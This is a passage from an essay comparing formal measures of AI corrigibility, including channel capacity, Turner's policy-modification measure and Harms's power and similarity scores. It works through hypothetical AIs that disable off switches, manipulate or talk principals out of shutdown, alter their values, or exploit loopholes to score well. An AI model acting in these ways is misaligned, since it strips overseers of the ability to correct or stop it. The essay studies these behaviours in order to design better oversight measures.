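The sum runs over all pairs of values, *p*(*x*) is the probability that *X* takes the value *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given *x*. If *X* and *Y* are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

Mutual information depends on how often each value of *X* occurs. If a principal never wants her AI off, the mutual information between her wish and the AI's behaviour is 0 bits, even if the off switch works perfectly. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any choice of *p*(*x*) can produce. It therefore describes the connection between *X* and *Y* regardless of how people use it.

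The difference matters for the three first actions in the shutdown game, where the principal wants the AI off with probability 0.4 unless it interferes. These values are a calculation for illustration, with *X* as her wish and *Y* as whether the AI stops:

| First action | Mutual information | Channel capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 0.97 bits | 1 bit |
| Disable the button | 0 bits | 0 bits |
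| Talk her out of wanting it off | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Channel capacity does not detect the persuasion, and neither does the test of whether the outcome follows her wish. Mutual information drops to 0, but it would also drop to 0 if an honest safety report had convinced her to leave the AI running.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed channel capacity as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. They wanted a measure that could guide an animal or a robot without a task-specific goal, and noticed that money, social status and a sugar-rich environment all give an agent more options. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting actions would be misleading, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

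Klyubin and colleagues measure the capacity of the channel from a sequence of *n* actions to what the agent's sensors register *n* steps later. If an agent has four actions with reliable effects and two of those effects are identical, its one-step capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. Noise lowers this capacity, and an agent that cannot influence anything it perceives has a capacity of 0. They call it "empowerment", but Harms uses that word for something different, so "channel capacity" is less ambiguous.

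*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that the measure concerns what an agent could do to its future, not what it actually does. The measure also doesn't account for whether that control is useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in total darkness. Evolution towards higher capacity will remove its eyes if there is nothing to see, but will preserve them if the creature can produce a flash that they detect. The ability to flash will also be preserved, whether or not it benefits the creature.

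### From a person's policy to the AI's policy

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, adapts this idea to correction. The channel now starts from the human's policy, and it ends at the policy that the AI has some time later:

corrigibility of π<sub>t</sub><sup>AI</sup> from *s*<sub>t</sub> by time *n* = max over *p*(Π<sup>human</sup>) of *I*(π<sub>t</sub><sup>H</sup>; π<sub>n</sub><sup>AI</sup> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, π<sub>t</sub><sup>AI</sup>)

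- π<sub>t</sub><sup>AI</sup> is the AI's present policy, which receives the score.
- *s*<sub>t</sub> is the present state of the world.
- π<sub>t</sub><sup>H</sup> is the human's present policy, including any instructions she would give the AI.
- π<sub>n</sub><sup>AI</sup> is the AI's policy at the later time *n*.
- Π<sup>human</sup> is the set of policies that the human is capable of thinking of and following.
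- *p*(Π<sup>human</sup>) is a probability distribution over that set. The maximum picks whichever distribution gives the most mutual information.

The quantities after the vertical bar are known in advance. At each step both players act and the world moves to a new state. A fixed rule, which neither player controls, determines each player's next policy from their previous policy, the state and both actions. For example, typing a new policy into a terminal might install it.

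The score measures the human's influence over the AI's policy, not over its actions. An AI that jumps left whenever the human jumps left may be following a single fixed policy. Turner points out that such an AI would not score highly, because nothing the human does changes its policy.

The following example is not Turner's. Suppose the human picks one of two policies for the AI, and the AI adopts the wrong one 10% of the time. If she picks each equally often, which gives the maximum here, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the AI's next policy. Once we know what she picked, the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. Other error rates give these scores:

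| How often the AI adopts the wrong policy | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

An AI that always does the opposite of what the human chose scores as well as one that always does what she chose. Turner acknowledges this and says the measure does not imply that the AI does what the human asks. The result is defensible if she knows about the reversal, since she can then choose the opposite of what she wants. But the formula doesn't require her to know. If she believes the controls work normally, every correction she makes will backfire and the score will still be 1 bit.

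### How the measure treats manipulation

Turner illustrates his measure with a game about painting a room red or blue. After the first turn, the human can paint the room or type a new policy for the AI into a correction terminal. The AI can disable the terminal, force a colour, persuade the human, or manipulate her with some chance of success. Forcing a colour overrides her corrections, so an AI that always does it has the minimum score. Almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room makes such a policy optimal.

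Successful manipulation also overrides her attempt to change the AI's policy. Suppose she can install either of two new policies, and manipulation succeeds 40% of the time, leaving the old policy in place. Her correction then takes effect 60% of the time, and the score is 0.6 bits, compared with 1 bit if the AI didn't manipulate her. The score therefore falls in proportion to how often this kind of manipulation works.

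Persuasion does not reduce the human's measured influence over the AI's policy in the game, because it stops a half-hearted attempt to paint the room but not a determined one. Turner reasons that a person can presumably ignore persuasion if she is determined to. He separates persuasion from manipulation by whether people's own goals still make a difference. After persuasion, people still buy shoes in the colour they like. If everybody buys red shoes regardless of which colour they like, somebody has manipulated them.

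The formula does not make that distinction, although it is a sensible one. The rules of the game specify which actions override the human. A reader objected that in the real world this would require a definition of manipulation, and that the AI would remain free to do anything the definition missed. Turner replied that he was offering an interesting measurement, not a solution.

The choice of Π<sup>human</sup> raises a similar problem. If it includes a policy of ignoring everything the AI says, even highly effective propaganda need not lower the score, although no real person may ever follow that policy. If it leaves out such policies, an honest warning that convinces everybody lowers the score, just as propaganda does. Someone has to judge what people are realistically capable of before calculating the score.

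### Which bits are worth having

The measure counts every distinguishable change equally. A terminal that lets the principal turn 100 cosmetic settings on or off independently gives her 100 bits of influence over the AI's policy, while a working off switch gives her 1 bit. Turner observes that an AI open to such trivial changes would score higher if people could also make changes that affect its decisions. In this example, though, adding the off switch would raise the score only from 100 bits to 101.

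Another reader imagined 10<sup>30</sup> good policies for the AI and 10<sup>50</sup> bad ones. A human who can install only the good policies has log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>30</sup>, or about 100 bits, of influence, while one who can install only the bad policies has about 166 bits. A human who could install every policy, good or bad, and then lost access to all the good ones would lose only about 10<sup>−20</sup> bits.

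An AI that tried to maximise the score could exploit this. The pseudonymous reader tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, argues that it would first let people change its behaviour in situations that never arise, since those changes would not interfere with its later efforts. It could also make correction conditional on something people would never agree to. In tailcalled's example, the AI does whatever people ask as long as they enter its eternal torture chamber. The formula takes the maximum over all distributions of human policies, so such a channel counts in full even if nobody would choose to use it.

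Turner partly answers the first problem. If the human can install every possible AI policy, steering her towards irrelevant changes lowers the score, because it removes other changes she could have made. He offers no answer to the second, and describes the measure as "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". He also says it is hard to measure, and it does not include what the human loses by making a correction. In his extreme case, the AI kills her just before changing its policy in the way she asked, and the score is high because her instruction took effect.

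The reader who imagined the 10<sup>50</sup> bad policies suggested weighting each change by how much people care about it or how likely they are to want it. Either weighting would require some account of people's goals, which other measures of human power already include.

### The choice of *n*

A correction takes time, so the score depends on the number of turns, *n*, before we measure it. Suppose the AI chooses between two actions in each of three situations, which makes eight possible policies. Each turn, the human can set its action for one situation, in a fixed order. Her influence is 1 bit after one turn, 2 bits after two and 3 bits after three. An AI that accepts her changes but restores its old policy on turn 4 would score 3 bits at *n* = 3 and 0 at *n* = 4.

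Checking the AI's policy at a later time does not always reveal that the human has lost the ability to correct it. In the painting game, disabling the terminal takes effect one step after the AI does it, so after the first turn, a human who types in a new policy at the moment the AI disables the terminal still gets her change. If the new policy persists, her choice determines the AI's policy at every later time, and the score measured from that moment stays high for every *n*. But unless the new policy switches the terminal back on, she can never correct the AI again. Detecting this requires a new measurement from a later starting point.

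Tailcalled observes that using the measure as a goal would require choosing a particular *n* or adding up the scores for every *n*. The definition doesn't specify which. In the same comment, tailcalled asks whether an AI should be corrigible only to the human's current policy or also to her later ones.

### Full control that comes too late

If a supervisor can reliably install any policy, the mutual information reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible policies. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls this ability perfect corrigibility and examines how much it protects people whose goals the agent does not yet know.

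To compare losses across different goals, he needs a common scale. An expected return can grow very large as the discount factor γ approaches 1. He therefore multiplies it by 1 − γ, which gives a weighted average of the reward per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has an expected return of 10 and a normalised value of 1. He then defines the proportional regret of a policy as the share of the attainable value that it loses:

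proportional regret = (best value − value of this policy) / (best value − worst value)

If the best policy is worth 10, the worst 0 and the agent's policy 7, the agent's regret is 0.3. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 or adding a constant to them leaves the regret unchanged.

Reversing the sign of all the rewards turns a regret of 0.3 into 0.7. The two regrets always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Turner concludes that if the true goal might be either of two opposites, no policy is guaranteed to lose less than half of the attainable value unless the agent can find out which goal is right.

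Correction allows a better guarantee. Suppose the agent follows some initial policy for *t* steps, visiting only states from which it can certainly return to its starting point within *k* steps, and the supervisor then installs the best policy for the true goal. Turner proves that the proportional regret is at most 1 − γ<sup>*t*+*k*</sup>, whatever the true goal is. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a return journey of 5 steps, people can lose at most about 14% of the attainable value if the correction comes after 10 steps, and about 42% if it comes after 50. Once *t* + *k* reaches 69, the limit is above one half and no longer improves on the best limit possible without correction.

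The guarantee depends on the agent being able to reverse its choices. Turner gives an example in which the agent must make an irreversible choice between two states before anyone can correct it. If one possible goal favours the first state and another favours the second, every policy risks the maximum regret of 1. The supervisor can still install any policy afterwards, so her influence in bits is at its maximum, but if the agent chose the other state, no policy can take it to the one she wanted.

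## A principal's power, defined through counterfactual values

Harms's 2024 measure concerns outcomes, not the AI's policy. It judges outcomes by a person's own values, and compares what happens when she acts on those values with what happens when she acts on other values picked at random. Harms calls the difference the person's power. Unlike a number of bits, it depends on how much she cares about the things she controls.

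### Four variables

Harms reduces the world to four variables:

- **Domain (*D*)** is the part of the world over which we want to measure her power, such as what she eats or whether a colleague likes her.
- **Actions (*A*)** are what she deliberately does, including doing nothing.
- **Values (*V*)** take the form of a value function *v*, which gives each possible state of the domain a number for how much she values it.
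- **Environment (*X*)** is everything that comes before her values, such as her genes, any brainwashing she has undergone and the AI's policy.

The environment has arrows to values, actions and the domain. Values have arrows to actions and the domain, and actions have an arrow to the domain. Harms averages out everything else, such as the principal's beliefs.

The arrow directly from values to the domain represents effects she does not intend. For example, someone may read what she wants from her face and act on it before she has done anything about it. Much of the definition is meant to separate these effects from the ones her values have through her actions.

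Harms assumes that every value function is possible in every environment, and that every action is possible under every value function. We can therefore ask what would happen in any environment if the principal valued something else.

We have to hold the environment fixed while we vary the principal's values. Harms imagines an AI that generates a random number and uses it both to choose what to optimise for and to set what a human wants. If we learn that this human wants cake, we can infer the number and therefore that the AI is providing cake. She gets what she wants, but not because she wants it. Fixing the environment also fixes the number, so imagining her with a different wish no longer changes what the AI provides.

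### Queen Alice's dinner

Alice is a queen with many servants, and the domain is her dinner. Of the three dishes available, she values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

Harms first tried to define power by comparing the principal's action with doing nothing. To see what goes wrong, suppose the servants bring a random dish if she orders nothing. A random dish is worth (−50 + 10 + 80) / 3, or about 13.3, to her on average. If the servants always bring what she orders, her dinner is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70 on average, so her power is about 57.

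Now suppose the servants can read her face, and as soon as she orders anything, they bring the dish they can see she wants. Her dinner is then always worth 80, and her power by this first definition rises to about 67, even though she would get pizza whichever dish she ordered.

The final definition separates the effect of the order from the effect of seeing who gives it. We imagine someone with other values giving the order that Alice would give. The servants are responding to the order if they bring what Alice would like, but the order made no difference if they bring what the other person would like.

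### Local power

Harms calls the result local power, because it applies to one environment *x* and one value function *v*:

local power(*x*, *v*) = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)]

E stands for the average over many random draws. For the first average, each draw has three steps:

1. Pick a counterfactual value function *v*′ from the reference distribution *Q*, which is a fixed distribution over possible value functions.
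2. Pick an action *a* that a person with values *v* might take in environment *x*.
3. Pick an outcome *d* that might follow from action *a* in environment *x* if the person's values were really *v*′.

The second average also begins by picking *v*′ from *Q*. We then pick an action *a*′ that a person with values *v*′ might take, and an outcome *d*′ that might follow from *a*′ if her values were *v*′. Both averages score the outcome by *v*, and in both, anything that shows in her face comes from *v*′. The only difference is that the action is based on *v* in the first average and on *v*′ in the second.

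For Alice's dinner, Harms lets *Q* give each dish a whole number from −100 to 100, with every number equally likely. No dish then has an advantage over the others, so in the second average all three arrive equally often, and their average worth to Alice is 13.3. Harms works out the first three kinds of servants in this table, and the fourth is an added illustration:

| Servants | First average | Second average | Local power |
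| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless: bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time, each other dish 15% | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 |
| Obedient: always bring the dish she ordered | 70 | 13.3 | 57 |
| Mind-reading: bring the favourite they see in her face and ignore the order | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Swapping: bring broccoli for pizza, cake for broccoli and pizza for cake, without her knowledge | −40.5 | 13.3 | −54 |

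With careless servants, she gets pizza 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 64.5% of the time, and each of the other dishes 17.75% of the time. That makes the first average 44.5.

In the first average, the mind readers see *v*′ in the face, so they bring a randomly chosen person's favourite. They do the same in the second average, so the two averages cancel.

A measure in bits would not distinguish the swapping servants from obedient ones, because each order still leads to exactly one dish. By Harms's measure, Alice's local power is negative, because ordering according to her own values gets her worse results than a random person's order would. If she discovers the swap and starts ordering cake to get pizza, her local power returns to 57. The definition uses the actions she would actually take, so her power depends on whether she knows how her controls work.

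Her power also depends on how well she can express herself. If she never ordered the wrong dish by mistake, obedient servants would give her a local power of about 67 instead of 57. Harms therefore expects an AI that wants to empower its principal to offer her good ways to put her values into words.

### Why mind readers score zero

With mind-reading servants, Alice eats pizza every night. It may seem strange to call her powerless, since her dinner is worth 80 to her, compared with 70 when the servants obey her and she sometimes orders the wrong thing.

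Harms intends this result. If the servants misread her one evening, she cannot correct them by giving an order. An AI in their position might be confident that it knows what its principal wants better than she can say. If she told it to shut down, it would keep running whenever it judged that shutting down was a bad way to satisfy her. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should act on what its principal wants only when she directs it to, even if it knows her wants perfectly.

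Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, sets comparable requirements for a measure of power between a person and an AI that can only give advice. The measure must track steering rather than luck, and the adviser's power must be exactly zero when its messages have no effect. Harms's measure likewise gives the principal zero power when her orders have no effect, so Alice counts as lucky rather than powerful when her servants can read her mind.

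The drawback is that the measure leaves out benefits that arrive whatever she does. If a better cook made every dish worth 10 more to her, both averages would rise by 10, so her local power with obedient servants would still be 57. Harms accepts this because he does not think kindness follows from corrigibility. He wants an AI that would hire the better cook if she asked for one.

### One scale for everybody's values

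We cannot infer the scale of a person's value function from her choices. If we multiplied all of Alice's values by 10,000, she would order the same dinners and accept the same gambles. The scale doesn't matter when we study Alice alone, but when we average over different value functions, the result depends on the arbitrary scale we choose for each.

Suppose that 99 value functions each have a local power of 50, and one more has a local power of 500,000 because we wrote it in larger numbers. The average is about 5,050, and 99% of it comes from that one function. An AI that raised the average would focus on that function and could ignore the others. Harms therefore puts every value function on the same bounded scale, a step called normalisation.

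On a bounded scale, the numbers have a definite meaning. If 100 is the best outcome that Alice can imagine, for her whole life and not just for dinner, and −100 is the worst, then valuing pizza at 80 means that she would as soon have pizza as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. (A queen who felt like this about pizza would be unusual.)

Harms could have gone further and stretched each value function until it filled the scale, with her favourite dish at 100 and her least favourite at −100. He decided against this because it assumes that the domain contains everything she cares about. These figures, which are an added calculation and not Harms's, show what stretching would do when the servants are obedient:

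| Person | Broccoli | Cake | Pizza | Local power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | −50 | 10 | 80 | 57 |
| Alice, stretched | −100 | −8 | 100 | 87 |
| A nearly indifferent Alice | −5 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| A nearly indifferent Alice, stretched | −100 | −8 | 100 | 87 |

After stretching, a queen who barely cares what she eats looks exactly as powerful as one who cares a great deal. The same would happen in any other domain, so control over the colour of the wallpaper would count for as much as control over whether an AI stops, as long as she had some preference about each.

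Leaving the values unstretched avoids this only if *Q* also reflects the difference in importance. In the dinner example, *Q* spreads each dish's value evenly from −100 to 100. If we treated wallpaper the same way, the people in *Q* would care about wallpaper as much as about food. For some domains to matter more than others, *Q* has to cover values about the whole world, most of which have little to do with wallpaper.

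### From local power to power

Local power depends on the values *v* that we start from. To get a single number for an environment, Harms averages over *Q* once more:

power(*x*) = the average of local power(*x*, *v*) when we pick *v* from *Q*

The definition now involves two independent picks from *Q*, one for the values used to judge the outcome and one for the counterfactual values. Alice's real values no longer appear in it. Her character matters only through how she would act in this environment given each possible set of values.

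In the dinner example, local power with obedient servants is 0.85 times the gap between the value of a person's favourite dish and the average value of all three dishes. The gap is 66.7 for Alice, but it averages about 50 across the people in *Q*, so power is about 43 with obedient servants and about 23 with careless ones.

Power is averaged over *v* because a measure based on Alice's real values would reward an AI for making those values more extreme. If she came to value pizza at 100 and both other dishes at −100, her local power with obedient servants would rise from 57 to 113, even though the servants treat her exactly as before. Her power, averaged over *v*, would stay at 43.

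*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) had already measured power by averaging over possible goals. Its measure, POWER, is the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect after its first step, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. For example, suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

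The stuck agent therefore scores 1/2 despite having no influence. Harms's definition corrects this by subtracting a second average. On the same scale, the stuck agent then has a power of 0, and the agent with a choice has a power of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 if it always picks the better state.

The two measures also behave differently when the distribution contains only one goal. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the choice of distribution. If the only possible goal is to be in a certain dead end, an agent in that dead end has the greatest POWER possible. Under Harms's definition, everyone's power is 0 when *Q* contains only one value function, however obedient their servants are, because *v*′ always equals *v* and the two averages are therefore identical.

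### Why *Q* has to be fixed in advance

Harms rejects using the best estimate of the distribution of the principal's actual values as *Q*, because the AI could then raise the score by changing what people want.

As an added illustration, suppose everybody values one dish at 100 and the other two at 0, always orders their favourite, and always gets it. Power is then 100 times the probability that two random people have different favourites. If 90% of people prefer pizza, 5% cake and 5% broccoli, that probability is 1 − (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.185, and power is 18.5. If an AI changes people's tastes so that each dish is the favourite of a third of them, power rises to 66.7, even though nobody has any more control over dinner than before.

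When power is negative, the incentive reverses. In the swapping-servants example, an AI could raise the score to 0 by giving everyone the same tastes, because the score is always 0 when *Q* has only one value function.

With the real distribution, Alice's power would also drop to 0 if an AI became certain of what she wants, because the distribution would shrink to a single value function. An off switch would then add nothing to her power if the AI was sure that she would never want to use it. Mutual information has the same weakness. Harms avoids it by choosing *Q* beforehand and keeping it the same in every environment. In the illustration above, if *Q* gives each dish a one-third chance of being the favourite, power is 66.7 before and after the scrambling, so the AI gains nothing from the scrambling.

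### Why *Q* favours simple values

Fixing *Q* in advance still requires choosing a distribution. Harms wants one that gives simpler value functions more weight, and he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. An even spread works for three dishes and a limited set of numbers, but most situations have infinitely many possible value functions, and equal probabilities for all of them can't add up to 1.

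He describes the probability of a value function as inversely proportional to its complexity. Read literally, this doesn't work either, because if complexity is the length of the shortest description and there is at least one value function of each length, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. The usual solution is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the description, so that a value function with a description 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. No program can calculate these weights exactly, which is a problem unless the domain is very small.

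A more serious worry is that real people's values are complicated, while *Q* gives more weight to values that are simple to describe. Suppose that Alice is allergic to nuts, and that an AI can give her control over either the nuts in her food or the colour of her plates. Suppose also that 90% of the weight in *Q* is on value functions that depend only on the colour, because these are simpler, and 10% is on value functions that depend only on the nuts. If the outcome matters equally under every function, control over the plates adds nine times as much to her power as control over the nuts. The measure would favour the plates even if the AI knew about her allergy.

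This drawback comes from the same decision that protects her values from interference. The more weight *Q* gives to what Alice really wants, the better the measure reflects which kinds of control are useful to her, but that weight has to come from somebody's beliefs about her. If designers fix those beliefs in advance, the AI cannot influence them, but any mistakes in them become permanent.

### Doing without a distribution

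Oberman requires a measure of power to be "prior-free", meaning that it uses no probability distribution over goals. He argues that a prior over rewards is the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking, such as those of Turner and colleagues. In his model, a person follows an AI's advice in some fraction ε of her behaviour and otherwise does what she had intended. Her power is a list with one entry for every possible utility function, and each entry is the value she can guarantee under that function whatever the AI advises.

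In his small example, one option is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Left alone, she always picks the first. If the AI always advises the second, she gets the first only when she is not following advice, so she can guarantee 1 − ε in each round, or 0.7 when ε = 0.3.

A list of guarantees often fails to rank two situations. A rich but housebound person and a poor but mobile one can each achieve some goals that the other cannot. To get a single number, Oberman uses the utility function that the person had at the start. This measure can't be manipulated by changing what she wants later, but it requires knowing what she originally wanted, which Harms's *Q* was meant to avoid.

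The two measures also treat good behaviour differently. Harms's definition takes the servants as they are, so obedient servants give Alice a local power of 57 even if they are strong enough to disobey. A guarantee has to hold against the worst advice the AI could give, so a helpful adviser and a harmful one with the same influence leave her with the same guarantee. Oberman adds a separate credit for an adviser that does help. Harms's approach is more useful for comparing the policies a powerful AI might follow, because those policies differ mainly in what the AI does with the same abilities. A guarantee is more useful to someone who does not trust the AI's policy to stay the same.

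### If the AI decides what she orders

A reader of Harms's essay asked what would stop the AI from manipulating the principal's actions while leaving her values alone. Some orders are easier to carry out than others, so if pizza is the easiest dish to provide, the AI might do best by getting Alice to order pizza every night.

Harms replied that this would leave her with no power, even though pizza is her favourite. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, then *a* and *a*′ are both "pizza", so the outcomes are the same in both averages and the difference is 0.

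Weaker pressure reduces her power proportionately less. If the AI makes her order pizza on half of all evenings and leaves her alone on the others, the two averages cancel on half the evenings, and her local power with obedient servants falls from 57 to 28. Harms suspects it can be proved that any pressure on her actions that doesn't come from her values reduces her power, but he has not proved it.

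Lies can reduce power in the same way. If she never orders the wrong dish by mistake, power with obedient servants is about 50. Suppose the AI then falsely tells her that the broccoli has gone off. If broccoli is her favourite, she orders the better of the other two dishes instead, and power falls to about 33.

Unlike the lie, a true warning does not reduce power, provided that the domain records whether the food was fresh as well as which dish she ate. Suppose that everybody values spoiled broccoli at −100. Power is about 33 both without the warning, when people who love broccoli order it and get spoiled food, and with it. So the measure penalises the lie but not the truth, a distinction that channel capacity and mutual information could not make for the off switch. But it gives the AI no credit for the warning. Saving broccoli-lovers from spoiled food raises the first average, but the warning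 raises the second average, which Harms subtracts, by just as much. Harms withdrew the measure because the subtraction also had a far worse consequence.

If the domain records only the dish, the true warning and the lie look identical, and both reduce power from 50 to 33. Whoever applies the measure must therefore choose a domain detailed enough to include the facts the AI might tell the principal.

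None of this protects Alice's values. Suppose the AI leaves her orders alone but gives her a craving for pizza, so she orders it every night. If she had wanted cake, she would have ordered cake and got it. Her actions still follow her values and *Q* has not changed, so her power is unchanged. Harms left such manipulation to a separate similarity term, which compares her values with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing.

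## Change in human values and the product-form score

Power does not measure changes to the values of Alice, the principal, so Harms's full score has two parts. One measures how much the AI's policy raises her power, and the other measures how far it changes her values.

### Empowerment compared with doing nothing

An AI cannot be sure which environment its principal is in. Harms therefore averages her power over the possible environments, weighted by how likely each one is under the AI's policy π. He then subtracts the same average for the null policy π<sub>0</sub>, under which the AI does nothing:

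empowerment(π) = E[power(*x*) | π] − E[power(*x*) | π<sub>0</sub>]

Suppose that if the AI does nothing, Alice's servants are equally likely to be obedient or mind-reading. Her power is about 43 with obedient servants and 0 with mind readers, so it averages 21.5. An AI policy of teaching the mind readers to follow orders raises the average to 43, for an empowerment of 21.5. A policy of teaching the obedient servants to ignore orders and read her face lowers the average to 0, for an empowerment of −21.5. The null policy, which is to do nothing, always has an empowerment of 0.

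Harms treats the policy as a cause of everything else in the environment. The AI can still respond to what it observes, because its policy already specifies the response. Similarly, a doctor whose policy is to give a certain treatment for a certain symptom doesn't need a new policy when a patient has that symptom.

An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to leave people's values alone. Power depends on the fixed distribution *Q* and not on what people really want, so changing their values would not lower the AI's score, and the AI would change them whenever that helped with something else.

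Suppose the servants are obedient and the AI can give Alice one of two training courses in ordering dinner. The intensive course stops her from ever ordering the wrong dish, which raises her power from about 43 to about 50, but it also gives her a craving for pizza that overwhelms her other tastes. The gentle course halves her mistakes and doesn't change her tastes. The intensive course has twice the empowerment of the gentle one, so an AI that maximised only empowerment would choose it.

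An AI whose overriding objective is to empower people, as Potham and Harms propose, therefore needs some account of which changes of mind it is allowed to cause.

### KL divergence and the similarity term

Harms compares two probability distributions over the principal's values. P(*V* | π) is the probability of each value function given only that the AI follows π, and P(*V* | π<sub>0</sub>) is the same distribution for the null policy. He does not use *Q* here because he designed it to leave out real people, and this part of the score is supposed to protect their values.

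A standard way to measure how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *R*) = Σ *P*(*v*) ln [*P*(*v*) / *R*(*v*)]

The sum runs over all value functions, and ln is the natural logarithm. KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To get a number between 0 and 1, Harms suggests the following similarity term, though he offers it only as one example of a suitable function:

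sim = exp(−KL)

Sim is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. Harms assumes that every value function always has nonzero probability, so sim never reaches 0.

KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose the principal would be equally likely to hold either of two sets of values if the AI did nothing, and the AI's policy changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%. With the policy's distribution first, KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and sim is about 0.69. With the null policy's distribution first, KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and sim is about 0.60. These figures and those in the table are added calculations, not Harms's:

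| Split of values under the AI's policy | sim, policy's distribution first | sim, null policy's distribution first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 |
| 60/40 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 90/10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 99/1 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 99.99/0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The order of the two distributions hardly matters for small changes, but it matters a great deal when the AI nearly eliminates a set of values. If the policy's distribution comes first, values that have become very rare get very little weight in the sum, so their disappearance lowers sim only slightly. If the null policy's distribution comes first, those values keep the weight they would have had without the AI, and sim falls towards 0.

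Harms's formula puts the policy's distribution first, so if the AI makes everybody hold values that would otherwise have had probability *p*, sim is exactly *p*. Making a 90% majority unanimous lowers the score by 10%, while converting everyone to an opinion held by one person in a thousand lowers it by 99.9%. The term therefore protects strongly against strange new values but does little to protect minorities.

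Sim can also fail to detect changes in values because it compares overall distributions, not individual people. Suppose Alice is equally likely to love cake or pizza, and the AI's policy is to find out which she loves and make her love the other instead. The policy changes her values in every case, but the split is still 50/50, so sim is 1. To detect this, we would have to compare what each possible Alice wants under the policy with what the same Alice would have wanted without it.

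### From a penalty for manipulation to a score

Harms's toy score for the shutdown game took away 200 points for manipulation without defining it. He can now offer a definition, which combines disempowerment with change in values:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim − 1

If the policy doesn't reduce the principal's power, the numerator is 1 and manipulation depends only on sim. Otherwise, the numerator grows by the amount of power she loses.

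With this definition, the old penalty turns out to be unusable. Almost anything an AI does has some tiny chance of changing the principal's values, so almost every policy would count as slightly manipulative and lose the full 200 points. Harms could have set a threshold, but he thought that the numbers in the toy score were arbitrary anyway. He replaced all of it with a single product:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim

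A policy with a sim of 0.999 now loses a thousandth of its score and not 200 points.

This added example applies both formulas to the shutdown game. The principal values the outcome she wants at 100 and the other at 0, and *Q* makes both wishes equally likely. If the button works, acting on her own wish gets her 100 and acting on a random wish gets her 50 on average, so her power is 50. If the button doesn't work, her power is 0. The button works half the time unless the AI repairs it, so her expected power under the null policy is 25. As before, she wants the AI off with probability 0.4 if it does not interfere, so an AI that talks her out of wanting that has a sim of about 0.6.

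| Policy | Empowerment | sim | Manipulation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the button | 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Repair it and talk her out of using it | 25 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only talk her out of using it | 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Disable the button | −25 | 1 | 25 | −25 |
| Disable it and talk her out of using it | −25 | 0.6 | 42 | −15 |

The score ranks the top two policies correctly, which neither power nor channel capacity could do. Both policies leave her with a working button, but the one that persuades her not to use it scores 40% lower.

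If empowerment is 0, however, the score is 0 whatever the AI does to her values. An AI that has no way to help her can therefore talk her out of any of them without lowering its score.

When empowerment is negative, changing the human's values raises the product-form score. An AI that disables the button scores −25, but it scores −15 if it also persuades her that she doesn't mind. The manipulation formula correctly ranks disabling and persuading below disabling alone, so the two formulas give opposite rankings. Dividing by sim instead of multiplying by it when empowerment is negative would remove this conflict.

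An agent that maximised the score exactly would never choose a policy with a negative score, because it could always do nothing and score 0. The problem arises when people use the score to compare existing systems, some of which may have reduced their principals' power. If two systems had reduced it equally, the one that had done more to change what people want would score higher.

The manipulation formula can rank actions differently depending on the scale we choose for values, because it adds 1 to a quantity whose size depends on that scale. On a scale from −100 to 100, disabling the button counts as about 37 times as manipulative as talking the principal out of using it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the order is reversed: disabling the button has a manipulation of 0.25, while talking her out of using it still has 0.67. The product-form score avoids this problem because changing the scale multiplies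 every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

A review of Harms's essays, *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), sums up the equation as empowerment times low impact.

But sim measures only the AI's impact on the principal's values. An AI that levelled a mountain range on her orders would still have a sim of 1 if her values were the same afterwards.

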